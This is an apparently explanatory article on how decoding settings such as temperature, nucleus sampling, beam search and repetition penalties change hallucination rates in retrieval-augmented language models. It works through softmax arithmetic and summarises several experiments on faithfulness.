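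Huang and colleagues made a simpler change to Llama 3 8B by switching off eight of its 32 feed-forward layers, the ones most active in unfaithful answers. Without further training, this lowered the average share of remembered answers on their real conflicts from 10.9% to 6.3% and raised the share of answers that matched the passage from 63% to 69%. The choice of layers mattered. Extra training on using passages gave 7.0% remembered answers by itself, 7.2% with random layers switched off, and 6.2% with the chosen layers switched off. Switching off ten or more layers made the model much worse at using passages, so these layers evidently do more than store facts.

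Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026), in *FACTUM*, found evidence against the idea that strong memory activity indicates hallucination. They studied two Llama 3 models that wrote reports from up to 15 documents and cited a document for each statement. The feed-forward layers made larger updates when a citation was correct than when the cited document did not support the statement. Other signs of a correct citation differed between the smaller and the larger model. Dassen and colleagues conclude that memory can corroborate what the model reads.

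The two results don't directly contradict each other, because Dassen and colleagues measured the size of each update, while Sun and colleagues measured its effect on word probabilities. A citation can also be wrong even when another passage supports the claim. Still, features modeled on those of Sun and colleagues detected wrong citations poorly, and for the larger model they were sometimes little better than guessing. A simple rule that more memory means more hallucination is probably wrong.

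Interventions can also work on a smaller scale. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) breaks a model's internal activity into many features and changes them one at a time. Turning down one feature of Llama 3.1 8B made the model continue a sentence with numbers that were not in the source, and turning it up made the model avoid specific numbers. This works only for features that become active before the hallucinated words, and some become active only during or after them. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) instead rescales attention while the model runs, so that the early layers process the question more fully before the passages influence it.

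### Which causes decoding settings can reach

*Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) sorts the causes of hallucination by whether they arise from the data, from training or from generating the answer. For someone choosing a temperature, whether the word the passages support is already the most probable one matters more. The table illustrates this with invented probabilities for the Harrow Bridge.

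| Situation | Supported continuation | Unsupported continuation | Greedy decoding gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| The passage has the year and memory agrees | 1932 (95%) | 1931 (1%) | 1932 |
| Memory contradicts the passage | 1932 (35%) | 1931 (60%) | 1931 |
| The user asks for the architect, whom the passage does not name | Declining to answer (30%) | Edith Marlow (45%) | Edith Marlow |
| Training taught the model to add an architect | End of the sentence (40%) | A phrase about the architect (55%) | A phrase about the architect |

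A lower temperature sharpens the probabilities, which removes the rare slip in the first row and any later errors that would have followed from it. In the other rows, it makes the hallucination more likely. In the second row, sampling at temperature 1 would still produce the right year about a third of the time, while greedy decoding would never produce it.

The same cause can produce some errors that greedy decoding prevents and others that it does not. If declining had a probability of 60% in the third row, greedy decoding would prevent the invented answer. Whether it prevents snowballing depends on how the first error arose. The errors Zhang and colleagues studied occurred with greedy decoding, so the wrong opening word was already the most probable one. Raising the temperature to 0.6 or 0.9 left the error rates similarly high. Zhang and colleagues thought beam search might help, because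 it keeps alternative openings as the answer continues and a better one could become more probable than the first choice, but they could not test it with OpenAI's models.

When the unsupported word is the most probable one, avoiding it requires changing the probabilities, for example through the prompt, the passages, further training or a decoding method that gives the passages more weight. Huang and colleagues tested one such prompt, which presented the passage as someone's opinion and instructed the model to answer from it. On the simplest ConFiQA questions, the prompt raised the share of answers that matched the passage from 26% to 66%, but on the real conflicts it lowered that share in all six sets of questions.

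## What each decoding setting does to the choice of words

The model assigns a score to each token in its vocabulary, and a formula called the softmax converts these scores into next-token probabilities. Most decoding settings either change the scores or exclude some tokens, so simple arithmetic can show when a setting makes a hallucination more likely.

### Temperature

At temperature T, a token i with score zᵢ has the probability

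pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where exp(x) is about 2.718 to the power of x and the sum runs over all tokens j. Suppose an answer so far reads "The Harrow Bridge opened in", and only four years can follow. The passage gives 1932, which has a score of 4.0. At T = 1, exp(4.0) is 54.6 and the four exponentials add up to 70.5, so 1932 has a probability of 77.4%.

| Year | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 1.5 |
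|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1932 | 4.0 | 95.0% | 77.4% | 63.6% |
| 1931 | 2.5 | 4.7% | 17.3% | 23.4% |
| 1928 | 1.0 | 0.2% | 3.9% | 8.6% |
| 1933 | 0 | 0.03% | 1.4% | 4.4% |

The ratio between two tokens' probabilities is exp((zᵢ − zⱼ)/T), so it depends only on the gap between their scores and on the temperature. If 1932 scores 1.5 higher than 1931, it is 4.5 times as likely at T = 1 and 20 times as likely at T = 0.5. The token with the highest score remains the most likely at any temperature.

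Now suppose the model's memory outweighs the passage, so that the wrong year, 1931, has a score of 4.0 and the right year, 1932, has a score of 2.5. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 then raises the chance of 1931 from 77.4% to 95.0% and reduces the chance of 1932 from 17.3% to 4.7%.

Hugging Face's *用于生成的工具*, a Chinese-language reference page for its Transformers software, includes an example in which GPT-2, a small model from 2019, completes the phrase "Hugging Face Company is" without retrieved passages. At temperature 1, one of two completions names an apparently invented founder. At a temperature close to 0, both describe the company as having been around for over 20 years. Hugging Face dates from 2016, so lowering the temperature made the output consistent but still false.

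Moderate cooling can help even when a wrong token comes first. The slope of the softmax shows why:

d(ln pᵢ)/dT = (z̄ − zᵢ)/T²

Here z̄ is the average of all the scores, weighted by their current probabilities. Lowering the temperature T raises the probability of every token whose score is above that average, which may include the second or third token. Suppose a wrong year has 35%, the right year has 30%, and 35 other wrong tokens have 1% each. At T = 0.5, the right year rises to 42% because the 35 improbable tokens lose most of their probability. Lowering T further shifts probability to the wrong year, and the right year falls to 35% at T = 0.25 and 18% at T = 0.1.

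The formula also treats a paraphrase the same way as an error. After "The Harrow Bridge", the next token could be "opened", "was" (as in "was finished in 1932") or "has" (as in "has been open since 1932"). All three can lead to a faithful answer, so lowering the temperature here only reduces the variety of wordings. It makes the answer more extractive if the passage's own wording is the most probable.

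### Small risks over a long answer

Sampling can pick a bad token at any step. Suppose that each step offers one good token with a probability of 99% and one bad token with a probability of 1%. If the draws are independent, the chance of at least one bad token in 100 is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Changing the temperature changes this figure greatly.

| Temperature | Risk per token | Risk over 100 tokens |
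|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01% | 1% |
| 1 | 1% | 63% |
| 1.5 | 4.5% | 99% |

Real draws differ in risk and depend on one another. An unlikely draw often changes only the wording, and most of the danger is in names, numbers and dates. A wrong token also makes later errors more likely, as in the snowballing that Zhang and colleagues studied. Errors therefore come in clusters, and putting a measured per-token error rate into the formula overstates the share of answers that contain an error. If 1% of tokens are wrong but the errors come in runs of five, a run starts at only 0.2% of tokens. About 18% of 100-token answers would then contain an error, though each of those would contain several.

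### Removing unlikely tokens

Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and nucleus (top-p) sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both then rescale the remaining probabilities to total 100%. With top-p at 0.9 and a temperature of 1, the year 1932 alone falls short of 90%, but 1932 and 1931 together reach 94.7%. Only these two years remain, at 81.8% and 18.2% after rescaling. The total risk of a wrong year falls from 22.6% to 18.2%, although 1931 becomes slightly more likely.

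Top-k with k = 2 gives the same result here, but it keeps two tokens at every step. After "The Harrow", it keeps a second token even though almost nothing but "Bridge" fits. At the start of a sentence, where dozens of openings may be good, it removes nearly all of them.

A newer option, min-p, sets the cutoff as a fraction of the top token's probability. Hugging Face's *Utilities for Generation* gives 0.01 to 0.2 as the usual range. At 0.1, the cutoff for the opening year is 7.7%, which again leaves 1932 and 1931.

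These settings interact with temperature. If the software applies temperature first, then at T = 0.5 the year 1932 alone has more than 90% of the probability, so sampling with a top-p of 0.9 is the same as greedy decoding at this step. At T = 1.5, top-p keeps three years and raises the probability of 1932 from 63.6% to 66.5%, which slightly offsets the effect of the high temperature.

None of these filters can remove the most probable token. When 1931 ranks first, top-p raises its chance from 77.4% to 81.8%. Zhang and colleagues made a similar argument about answers that begin with a hasty "yes" or "no". Top-k and top-p only narrow the choice, so they can only make such an opening more likely. The filters can also remove the right token, as they would if 1932 ranked third with 3.9%.

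Default decoding settings differ between programs. According to Hugging Face's *Generation*, Transformers uses greedy decoding unless someone turns sampling on. vLLM, a program for running language models on servers, samples from the whole vocabulary at temperature 1 by default. Two teams that both leave the settings unchanged may therefore be running very different systems, although a model's own configuration can override some defaults.

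### Beam search

Beam search compares whole sequences. It scores each partial answer by the sum of the logarithms of its token probabilities:

S = log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ

The answer with the highest sum of log probabilities also has the highest product of probabilities. With two beams, beam search extends both partial answers by every possible token, keeps the two best results and repeats. With one beam, it is the same as greedy decoding.

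Suppose a user asks whether the Harrow Bridge opened before 1930. "Yes" has a probability of 55% and "No" has 45%, so greedy decoding begins with "Yes". No continuation fits both this opening and the passage, and the most likely one has a probability of only 40%. After "No", the continuation "it opened in 1932" has a probability of 80%. The whole answers have probabilities of 0.55 × 0.40 = 0.22 and 0.45 × 0.80 = 0.36, so a search with two beams returns the correct one. Zhang and colleagues thought beam search might prevent snowballing in this way.

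The search can fail in the same situation. If "Yes" led to the false "it opened in 1928" with a probability of 80%, the search would return the wrong answer, with a total probability of 0.44. Lamba and colleagues point out that beam search can entrench a high-probability hallucination. A more probable answer is more faithful only if the model's probabilities favor what the passages support. In *Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization*, Wan, Liu and colleagues (2023) found beam search more faithful than nucleus sampling for news summaries, so the probabilities apparently did favor what the source supported in that case.

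### Length settings

The sum of log-probabilities favors short answers, because every additional token has a probability below 1 and so adds a negative number. A 3-token answer in which each token has a probability of 60% scores −1.53 and beats a 12-token answer with 85% per token, which scores −1.95.

Length normalization corrects this by dividing the score by a power of the length:

normalized score = S / nᵅ

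Hugging Face calls the exponent α the "length penalty", a confusing name because larger values favor longer answers. The default is 1, which makes the score an average per token. The short answer then scores −0.51 and the long one −0.16, so the long one ranks higher.

Averaging can also raise the score of an answer that includes an unsupported addition. If the model adds eight tokens about an invented architect to the 12-token answer, and each has a probability of 90%, the average improves from −0.16 to −0.14, while the unnormalized sum falls to −2.79. The rest of a name is usually easy to predict from its first part, so an average of 90% is plausible even if the model guessed the first part.

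A minimum length can force hallucination more directly. The software sets the probability of the end token to zero until the answer is long enough, so the model must keep writing. In an example from Hugging Face, a small model completes "A number:" with "one" and stops. With a higher minimum, it continues to "one thousand, nine hundred and ninety-four". The extra words are harmless there because any number is acceptable. But the Harrow Bridge passage contains only an opening year and the length of the work, so with a 100-token minimum the model would have to repeat these facts or add others from memory.

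For most language models, the `min_length` setting in Transformers counts the prompt as well as the answer. A prompt with several retrieved passages usually exceeds the minimum, so the setting has no effect. `min_new_tokens` counts only the answer, so it does force extra text.

A maximum length cuts the answer off, possibly just before a qualification such as "but that bridge collapsed in 1951". It doesn't make the model write more concisely. Hugging Face demonstrates a gentler method that raises the end token's score step by step after a chosen point. With a hard limit of 30 tokens, a sample text broke off after "Although". When the score rose slowly, the text ended at the full stop before "Although", but when it rose quickly, the text broke off after "which".

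### Repetition penalties

A repetition penalty lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared. It usually divides a positive score by a number above 1 and multiplies a negative one by it. In retrieval-augmented generation, the prompt contains the retrieved passages, so if the penalty counts tokens in the prompt, it also lowers the scores of the words in those passages.

| Setting | What it counts |
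|---|---|
| Repetition penalty (Transformers) | Prompt and answer for most language models, unless the user excludes the prompt |
| Repetition penalty (vLLM) | Prompt and answer |
| Presence and frequency penalties (vLLM) | Answer only |
| Ban on repeated n-grams (Transformers) | Prompt and answer for most language models |

In both programs, then, the ordinary repetition penalty lowers the scores of words from the passages by default. Suppose 1932 appears in the passage and the other three years do not. A penalty of 1.2, which Hugging Face says the original proposal suggested, lowers the score of 1932 from 4.0 to 3.33. Its probability falls from 77.4% to 63.8%, and that of 1931 rises from 17.3% to 27.7%. Unlike temperature, a repetition penalty can also change the order of the tokens. Above a penalty of 1.6, the wrong year, 1931, ranks first, and even greedy decoding produces it.

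The effect also depends on the size of the scores. Adding 10 to all four scores leaves the original probabilities unchanged, but a penalty of 1.2 now reduces the score of 1932 from 14 to 11.7, below the 12.5 of 1931. The probability of the right year drops to 25%, and the probability of 1931 rises to 57%. A penalty that is harmless with one model may therefore cause errors with another.

Such a penalty discourages copying, which can make answers more abstractive. This can work for ordinary words like "opened", which have faithful alternatives, but the penalty also lowers the scores of dates and names, which have none. Excluding the prompt from the count avoids this problem, and Transformers allows this through its `prompt_ignore_length` setting.

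Banning repeated n-grams is harsher. If no run of three tokens may occur twice and the passage contains "opened in 1932", the model cannot write 1932 after "opened in". The probability of 1932 becomes zero, and that of 1931 rises to 76.6%. The model could have given the right year by wording the sentence differently, but it is too late for that once it has written "opened in". Hugging Face warns that even without retrieved passages, a ban on repeated pairs could limit an article about New York to a single mention of the city's name.

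Presence and frequency penalties are safer for copied facts because they apply only to tokens already in the answer. A presence penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the token's score, while a frequency penalty subtracts an amount for each occurrence. They can still cause errors in long answers. For example, after three mentions of 1932, a frequency penalty of 0.5 has lowered its score by 1.5, which eliminates its lead over 1931.

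Transformers also has a setting that does the opposite and rewards tokens from the prompt, to avoid hallucination in tasks such as summarization. At a strength of 1.2, it would raise the score of "1932" to 4.8 and its probability to 88.4%. But it rewards every token in the prompt, including those that don't answer the question. In Hugging Face's example, the prompt mentions Alice and Bob and then asks for a third member's name. A small model correctly writes that the name "was not mentioned" when the reward is off, but hallucinates the answer "Bob" when it is on. More selective methods try to avoid this by comparing the probabilities with and without the passages.

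### What temperature 0 does not guarantee

Setting T = 0 would make the softmax formula divide by zero, so programs decode greedily instead. At this setting, vLLM also switches off top-p, top-k and min-p.

Greedy decoding can get stuck repeating a sentence. Models learn to continue patterns, so a sentence that has already appeared twice may become the most probable continuation, and each further copy strengthens the pattern. Sampling can end the loop. If each token of a ten-token sentence has a 5% chance of breaking the pattern, each repetition has about a 40% chance of ending it. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the loop can continue until the answer reaches its maximum length. vLLM has an optional detector that stops such loops early. Repeating a supported sentence makes the answer useless, though it isn't a hallucination. It may also lead an operator to turn on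 a repetition penalty, with the risks described above.

Temperature 0 doesn't guarantee the same answer every time. Computers round the results of additions, so the order in which they add numbers can change the last digits. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out as 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes out as 0.6. A server that processes several users' questions together may add numbers in a different order depending on how many questions there are. If two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can decide which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer may then diverge. A fixed random seed doesn't prevent this, because decoding at temperature 0 makes no random draws.

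### Two opposite claims about low temperature

Two recent surveys disagree about whether lowering the temperature reduces hallucination. Gumaan (2025), in *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models*, recommends a lower temperature or nucleus sampling because they keep out improbable tokens and so indirectly reduce hallucination. Lamba and colleagues list low temperature among the causes of hallucination because it concentrates probability on the most likely token even when that token is wrong. Neither survey supports its claim with a measurement. Both cite the same work by Holtzman and colleagues, which Gumaan describes as a study of repetitive text.

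Each claim is right about a different situation. Lowering the temperature helps when the most probable token is supported by the passages and can do harm when it is not. Gumaan's survey also notes that models sometimes state a wrong fact with high confidence.

A real system faces both situations, so the overall effect depends on how common each is. Suppose 100 users each ask when a different bridge opened. For 90 of the questions, the scores match the first table. For the other 10, the right year has the second-highest score. The table below gives the expected number of wrong answers.

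| | T = 1.5 | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 questions, right year first | 32.8 | 20.3 | 4.5 | 0 |
| 10 questions, wrong year first | 7.7 | 8.3 | 9.5 | 10 |
| All 100 | 40.4 | 28.6 | 14.0 | 10 |

Cooling reduces errors overall, though it increases them on the ten difficult questions. With these scores, greedy decoding makes fewer errors than sampling at temperature 1 if the wrong year ranks first in fewer than 57% of the questions. Gumaan's advice is therefore probably right for most systems with reasonably good passages. The benefit shrinks as models become more certain. If the right year had a probability of 99% in each of the other 90 questions, sampling at temperature 1 would get only about one of them wrong, so cooling could prevent only about one error there.

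The errors that remain under greedy decoding are also harder to notice. Gumaan describes a way to detect hallucinations by asking the same question several times and checking whether the answers agree. At temperature 1, the model would give the right year for the ten difficult questions about one time in six, and the disagreement among its answers would be a warning. Under greedy decoding, it would give the same wrong year almost every time.

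## Experiments on temperature, sampling and beam search

How much a lower temperature helps depends on how often the passages support the model's most probable word, which can only be measured by experiment. In early experiments on small models, sampling made the output clearly less faithful. In recent tests of newer chat models, temperature had little effect on how often the models invented answers, although some models generated text without stopping at temperature 0.

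### An early test with a chatbot

Shuster, Poff and colleagues (2021), in *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation*, built chatbots that retrieved Wikipedia passages and replied from them. They tested these on recorded conversations in which one of the two people had Wikipedia text to draw on. Because they knew which text the person had used for each reply, they could measure how many words a chatbot's reply shared with it. Their score, Knowledge F1, combines the share of the reply's words that occur in the text (a) with the share of the text's words that occur in the reply (b):

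Knowledge F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

The table gives this score as a percentage, along with the same kind of overlap between the chatbot's reply and the person's.

| Decoding | Knowledge F1, no retrieval | Knowledge F1, five passages | Overlap with the person's reply, five passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 17.6 | 27.8 | 22.8 |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.3 | 16.0 | 23.5 | 22.5 |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.9 | 13.6 | 20.2 | 19.4 |
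| Top-k sampling, k = 10 | 14.4 | 19.9 | 20.2 |

Beam search gave the highest Knowledge F1 both with and without retrieval. With retrieval, switching from beam search to nucleus sampling at p = 0.9 lowered the score by 7.6 points, about three quarters of the gain from retrieval. At p = 0.3 it fell by 4.3 points, even though the replies were almost as similar to the person's as beam search replies were. Shuster and colleagues inferred that sampled replies can be just as fluent and still contain more hallucinations.

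The evidence for this is indirect, because nobody checked the replies from the different decoding methods for hallucination. People rated 100 replies from each of nine chatbots, and across the nine, Knowledge F1 had a correlation of −0.95 with hallucination. But one chatbot had no retrieval and hallucinated in 68% of its replies, compared with 8% to 22% for the others, so it probably accounts for much of the correlation. Knowledge F1 also partly measures copying. Beam search may have scored higher because it copied more, or because the researchers set a minimum length for it, and a longer reply can include more of the source's words.

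Another experiment banned the model from repeating three-token sequences that had already appeared in the conversation. With beam search, this lowered Knowledge F1 from 27.8 to 26.7, presumably because the model could no longer repeat some names. The ban didn't cover the retrieved passages, where it could have stopped the model from repeating the facts themselves.

### Human ratings of news summaries

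Wan and colleagues used BART, a model with 406 million parameters, to summarize articles from two collections, CNN/DM (CNN and the Daily Mail) and XSum (the BBC). For each decoding method and collection, crowd workers rated 200 summaries as having a major factual error, a minor one or none. Three workers rated each summary, and the majority decided. The table shows the share of summaries with no factual error.

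| Decoding | CNN/DM | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 92.5% | 45.0% |
| Beam search, 10 beams | 98.0% | 43.5% |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.9 | 81.5% | 32.0% |

Sampling did worse than greedy decoding on both collections, by 11 and 13 percentage points. Beam search helped only on CNN/DM, where it produced 11 more error-free summaries than greedy decoding and no major errors. On XSum it produced three fewer error-free summaries than greedy decoding, which is effectively no difference.

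The difference between the collections probably comes from the training data. Maynez and colleagues found that most of XSum's reference summaries contain unsupported additions. If the model has learned to give such additions a high probability, searching for more probable sentences doesn't remove them. Even greedy decoding left errors in 55% of the XSum summaries, and sampling added only 13 percentage points.

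Sampling did not make the summaries more informative either. Wan and colleagues showed people five summaries of each article and asked which was the most informative and which the least. A method's score was the percentage of times people chose its summary as the most informative minus the percentage of times they chose it as the least. Nucleus sampling scored −20.5 on XSum and −23.8 on CNN/DM, while greedy decoding scored 3.0 and −8.2.

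Wan and colleagues also found that, as the number of beams grew, the candidate summaries included more faithful ones, according to automatic metrics, but the candidate that beam search returned improved only slightly. The probability score beam search uses is therefore a poor indicator of which candidate is most faithful, and they then developed methods that choose between candidates with a faithfulness metric.

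### Five decoding methods on 37 models

Both experiments used small models that predate the current generation of chat models. Kulkarni and colleagues compared greedy decoding, beam search and three kinds of sampling (top-k, top-p and drawing from the whole vocabulary) on 37 models with between 125 million and 70 billion parameters. They used two sets of tasks: FaithDial, which gives the model a text to use in a conversation, and TruthfulQA, which provides no text and asks questions that are often answered with popular misconceptions.

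Greedy decoding and beam search produced fewer hallucinations than sampling. The decoding method had a statistically significant effect on all nine metrics for FaithDial and on eight of the nine for TruthfulQA. Most of these metrics agree poorly with human judgment, and some only measure word overlap. However, the effect was also significant on both datasets for the language-model judge, the most reliable of the metrics.

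A significant effect is unlikely to be due to chance, but it can still be small. With 37 models, a tiny difference can reach significance if it is consistent enough. The result therefore supports the direction of the earlier findings, but it does not show how many hallucinations a team would avoid by turning sampling off. It also does not show what happens at intermediate temperatures, because the comparison was between decoding methods, not temperatures.

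### A large test of temperature

In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026) of Kamiwaza AI tested 35 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0, with eight runs at each setting. The models had between 1 billion and 480 billion parameters, and the experiment processed 172 billion tokens.

Roig's software filled a database with facts and then used templates to turn them into documents. Because the database contained every fact in the documents, the software could score the answers without a judge. The prompts contained 32,000, 128,000 or 200,000 tokens of documents. Roig tested all 35 models at the shortest length, 26 at the middle length and 11 at the longest.

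Some questions were traps that asked about things none of the documents mention, or about a detail that a particular document leaves out, such as the architect in the Harrow Bridge example. The fabrication rate is the share of trap questions that a model gets wrong, usually by inventing an answer instead of declining.

The table shows the fabrication rates of seven of the models. Each figure is the model's lowest rate across the four temperatures, so a team that hasn't tuned the temperature should expect a slightly higher rate.

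| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.2% | 3.2% | not tested |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 6.4% | 7.4% | not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.0% | 8.0% | 10.3% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.0% | 13.8% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 19.8% | 22.1% | 33.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.1% | 38.8% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.5% | 56.7% | not tested |

The choice of model mattered most. With 32,000 tokens of documents, the models' lowest fabrication rates ranged from 1.2% for GLM 4.5 to 78.3% for Granite 4.0 H Tiny, with a median of about 26%. Model size was a poor predictor of the rate. Llama 3.1 fabricated answers to 40.0% of the trap questions with 8 billion parameters, 49.5% with 70 billion and 26.5% with 405 billion. Models from the same developer often had similar rates, which Roig attributes to how they were trained.

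A model's skill at finding facts was also a poor predictor of how often it fabricated answers. GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B both answered about 90% of the ordinary single-document questions correctly, but GLM fabricated answers to 3.4% of the trap questions and Llama to 49.5%. A team that tests a system only on questions its documents can answer would not notice this difference.

Longer prompts usually increased fabrication. Between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, each model's lowest fabrication rate rose for 19 of the 26 models, and the median change was an increase of about 4 percentage points. Between 32,000 and 200,000 tokens, it rose for all 11 models by a median of about 10 points. GLM 4.6 was among the better models at the two shorter lengths but fabricated answers to most of the trap questions at 200,000 tokens.

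These rates may not apply to a typical retrieval system, whose prompt contains a few passages and may be much shorter than 32,000 tokens. A shorter prompt should make fabrication less common. But a search step selects the passages most similar to the question, and a passage that almost answers the question may cause more fabrication than many unrelated documents do.

### Does a higher temperature reduce fabrication?

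Roig concludes that higher temperatures reduce fabrication for most models, based on 90 combinations of model, prompt length and hardware. The fabrication rate was lowest at a temperature of 0.4, 0.7 or 1.0 in 48 of them (53%), and at 0 in the other 42.

This comparison sets temperature 0 against three higher temperatures. If temperature made no difference and all four settings were equally likely to produce the least hallucination, one of the three higher settings would do so in 75% of the 90 combinations, or about 67. One of them did so in only 48. Temperature 0 produced the least hallucination in the other 42, almost twice as many as expected by chance.

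Roig found the lowest fabrication rate at temperature 0 in 47% of cases, but this does not make 0 the best choice for limiting fabrication. If fabrication rose steadily with temperature in half of the models and fell steadily in the other half, the lowest rate would be at 0 half the time and at 1 the other half. Roig's count is therefore consistent with a mixture of models that respond in opposite ways, as the arithmetic of the softmax would predict. Comparing fabrication rates at 0 and 1 directly would be more informative than counting how often each temperature had the lowest rate.

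Temperature 0 gave the best overall accuracy, which includes the ordinary questions, in 60% of the combinations. This is better evidence for a low temperature, since it exceeds the 50% that opposite trends could produce. The differences were small, though. With 32,000 tokens of documents, the typical gap between a model's best and worst temperatures was about 2 percentage points. A few models had larger gaps, including 8.8 points for Llama 3.2 3B and 7.9 for Llama 3.1 405B. At 200,000 tokens, most gaps were below 2 points.

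Roig doesn't report a typical gap for fabrication, but the published figures show that a team would gain little by choosing the temperature to minimize fabrication alone. At 32,000 tokens, the median gap between a model's fabrication rate at its most accurate setting and its lowest rate at any setting was 0.2 percentage points. The largest gap was 3.5 points, for Llama 3.1 70B. These gaps are partly due to differences between servers, because each model's lowest rate was the lowest across hardware as well as temperature.

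Differences between servers can be as large as the effect of temperature. At temperature 0, Qwen3 235B had fabrication rates of 24.0% and 21.6% on two servers with the same hardware. The gap was larger for DeepSeek V3.1, whose rate at temperature 0 was 6.4% on Nvidia chips and 14.4% on AMD chips. Roig suspects that different versions of the vLLM software caused this gap. Raising the temperature on the Nvidia chips increased the rate only to 8.4%.

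### Endless outputs at temperature 0

Temperature had a clearer effect on whether models finished their answers. Roig counted the responses that reached the maximum length and treated them as cases where the model was stuck in a loop. The table shows five of the ten most affected combinations of model and prompt length.

| Model and prompt length | T = 0 | T = 0.4 | T = 0.7 | T = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
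| Llama 3.2 3B, 32,000 tokens | 3.23% | 1.65% | 1.18% | 0.20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 128,000 tokens | 14.05% | 10.64% | 6.34% | 2.05% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B, 200,000 tokens | 4.80% | 4.21% | 3.00% | 1.82% |
| GLM 4.6, 200,000 tokens | 4.64% | 3.79% | 2.15% | 0.14% |
| GLM 4.7, 200,000 tokens | 2.59% | 1.57% | 0.34% | 0.05% |

In eight of the ten combinations, the share of endless outputs fell with each increase in temperature. This fits greedy decoding's tendency to get stuck in loops that sampling can break. Roig emphasizes that the rate for GLM 4.7 was 48 times as high at temperature 0 as at 1.0. The absolute difference is about 2.5 responses in 100.

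With 32,000 tokens of documents, most models produced almost no endless outputs at any temperature, so the problem mainly affects systems with long prompts. Even a low rate can matter in those systems. GLM 4.7 failed to finish 0.29% of its responses at 128,000 tokens and temperature 0. Roig estimates that at that rate, a company with 1,000 users who each ask ten questions a day would have about 640 failed queries a month.

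Roig recommends a temperature of 0.4 or 0.7 as a compromise. This is reasonable for long prompts, where most models lose little accuracy. For short prompts, the experiment gives little reason to raise the temperature above 0. Roig also suggests testing repetition penalties as another way to prevent loops, but these can make a model less likely to reproduce names and dates from the passages. An operator could also keep the temperature at 0 and rerun only the unfinished answers at a higher one.

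### Eleven temperatures in a university's policy assistant

A more typical retrieval system gave a similar result in a much smaller experiment. In *Unjamming Deferrals*, Farinas, Garcia and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that answers students' questions about postponing exams. For each question, it retrieves six passages from a small collection of policy documents and tells the model to use only those documents. The researchers ran Llama 3.2 3B on 43 test questions, three times at each of 11 temperatures from 0 to 1.

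They scored the answers from 0 to 2 for groundedness (which corresponds to faithfulness) and for correctness. Average groundedness varied only between 1.556 and 1.641, and average correctness between 1.295 and 1.372. Neither rose or fell consistently with temperature. The range for groundedness is equivalent to about four of the 43 answers changing by one point.

The choice of model again had a larger effect than temperature. When Farinas and colleagues ran seven models at a temperature of 0.3, average groundedness ranged from 1.385 for Llama 3.2 1B to 1.829 for GPT-5.4, a spread about five times as large as the one across temperatures. They advise institutions to work on the prompt, the model and the numerical precision at which it runs before adjusting the temperature.

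The test makes a large effect of temperature unlikely for this assistant, but with only 43 questions it could easily have missed a difference of a few percentage points in the hallucination rate. Some of the questions were attacks that a filter blocked before they reached the model, so temperature could not affect those responses. The automated judge that the researchers used in their model comparison also agreed only moderately with human raters on groundedness.

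### Confident errors that sampling repeats

A flat result like this could mean that the model is rarely uncertain, so sampling usually picks the same words as greedy decoding. If so, the model should also tend to repeat its mistakes when the decoding settings change. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Alignment Paradox* by resampling wrong answers. Their models answered 22,267 factual questions from memory, without retrieved passages.

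The researchers first generated answers with greedy decoding and picked out the confident errors, meaning wrong answers whose tokens had a geometric mean probability of at least 95%. For each confident error, they then sampled ten new answers to the same question at a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.9. For 68.4% of the chat models' confident errors, resampling produced the same wrong answer.

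This result is less surprising because the researchers had selected errors with very high probabilities. A temperature of 0.7 raises such probabilities further, and top-p at 0.9 then removes every alternative to a token that has at least 90%. Confident errors made up between 2.5% and 9.3% of the chat models' answers, while around half of their answers were wrong with lower confidence, so the result does not show that most wrong answers persist. Sampling would change many of the lower-confidence errors more easily, though not necessarily to the right answer.

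The persistent errors are a problem for methods that detect hallucinations by disagreement among sampled answers. One such method separated right from wrong answers fairly well for base models, which have not yet been trained as chat models, scoring 0.78 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. For chat models it scored 0.51. In a separate test on Llama 3 8B, a majority vote among ten samples eliminated only 6.8% of the confident errors.

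Retrieved passages might correct many of these errors by making the right answer more probable, but they would not correct all of them, since models sometimes give a remembered answer even when the passage contradicts it. This experiment tested memory alone, so it leaves open how often a confident error persists when the right passage is in the prompt.

### What the designs can and cannot show

Chat training may partly explain why the early and recent results differ. *The Alignment Paradox* also measured how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible first tokens of an answer. For one version of Llama 3.1 8B, the average spread was equivalent to a choice among about 38 equally likely tokens before chat training and about seven after it. Sampling has fewer chances to go wrong when the probability is more concentrated. However, these measurements come from answers without passages,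 and nobody has tested this explanation by repeating the early experiments on the same model before and after chat training.

Small experiments can detect only large effects. Suppose a lower temperature reduces the share of answers with a hallucination from 10% to 8%. An experiment would need about 3,200 independent answers at each temperature to have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level. Wan and colleagues had 200 summaries for each method and collection, which was enough to detect the harm from sampling but not a difference of two points. Farinas and colleagues had 129 answers at each temperature. Roig's percentages imply about 1,000 answers to trap questions for each setting with the shortest prompts, but these come from running the same questions eight times. At temperature 0, the runs mostly repeat one another, so the extra runs add little information.

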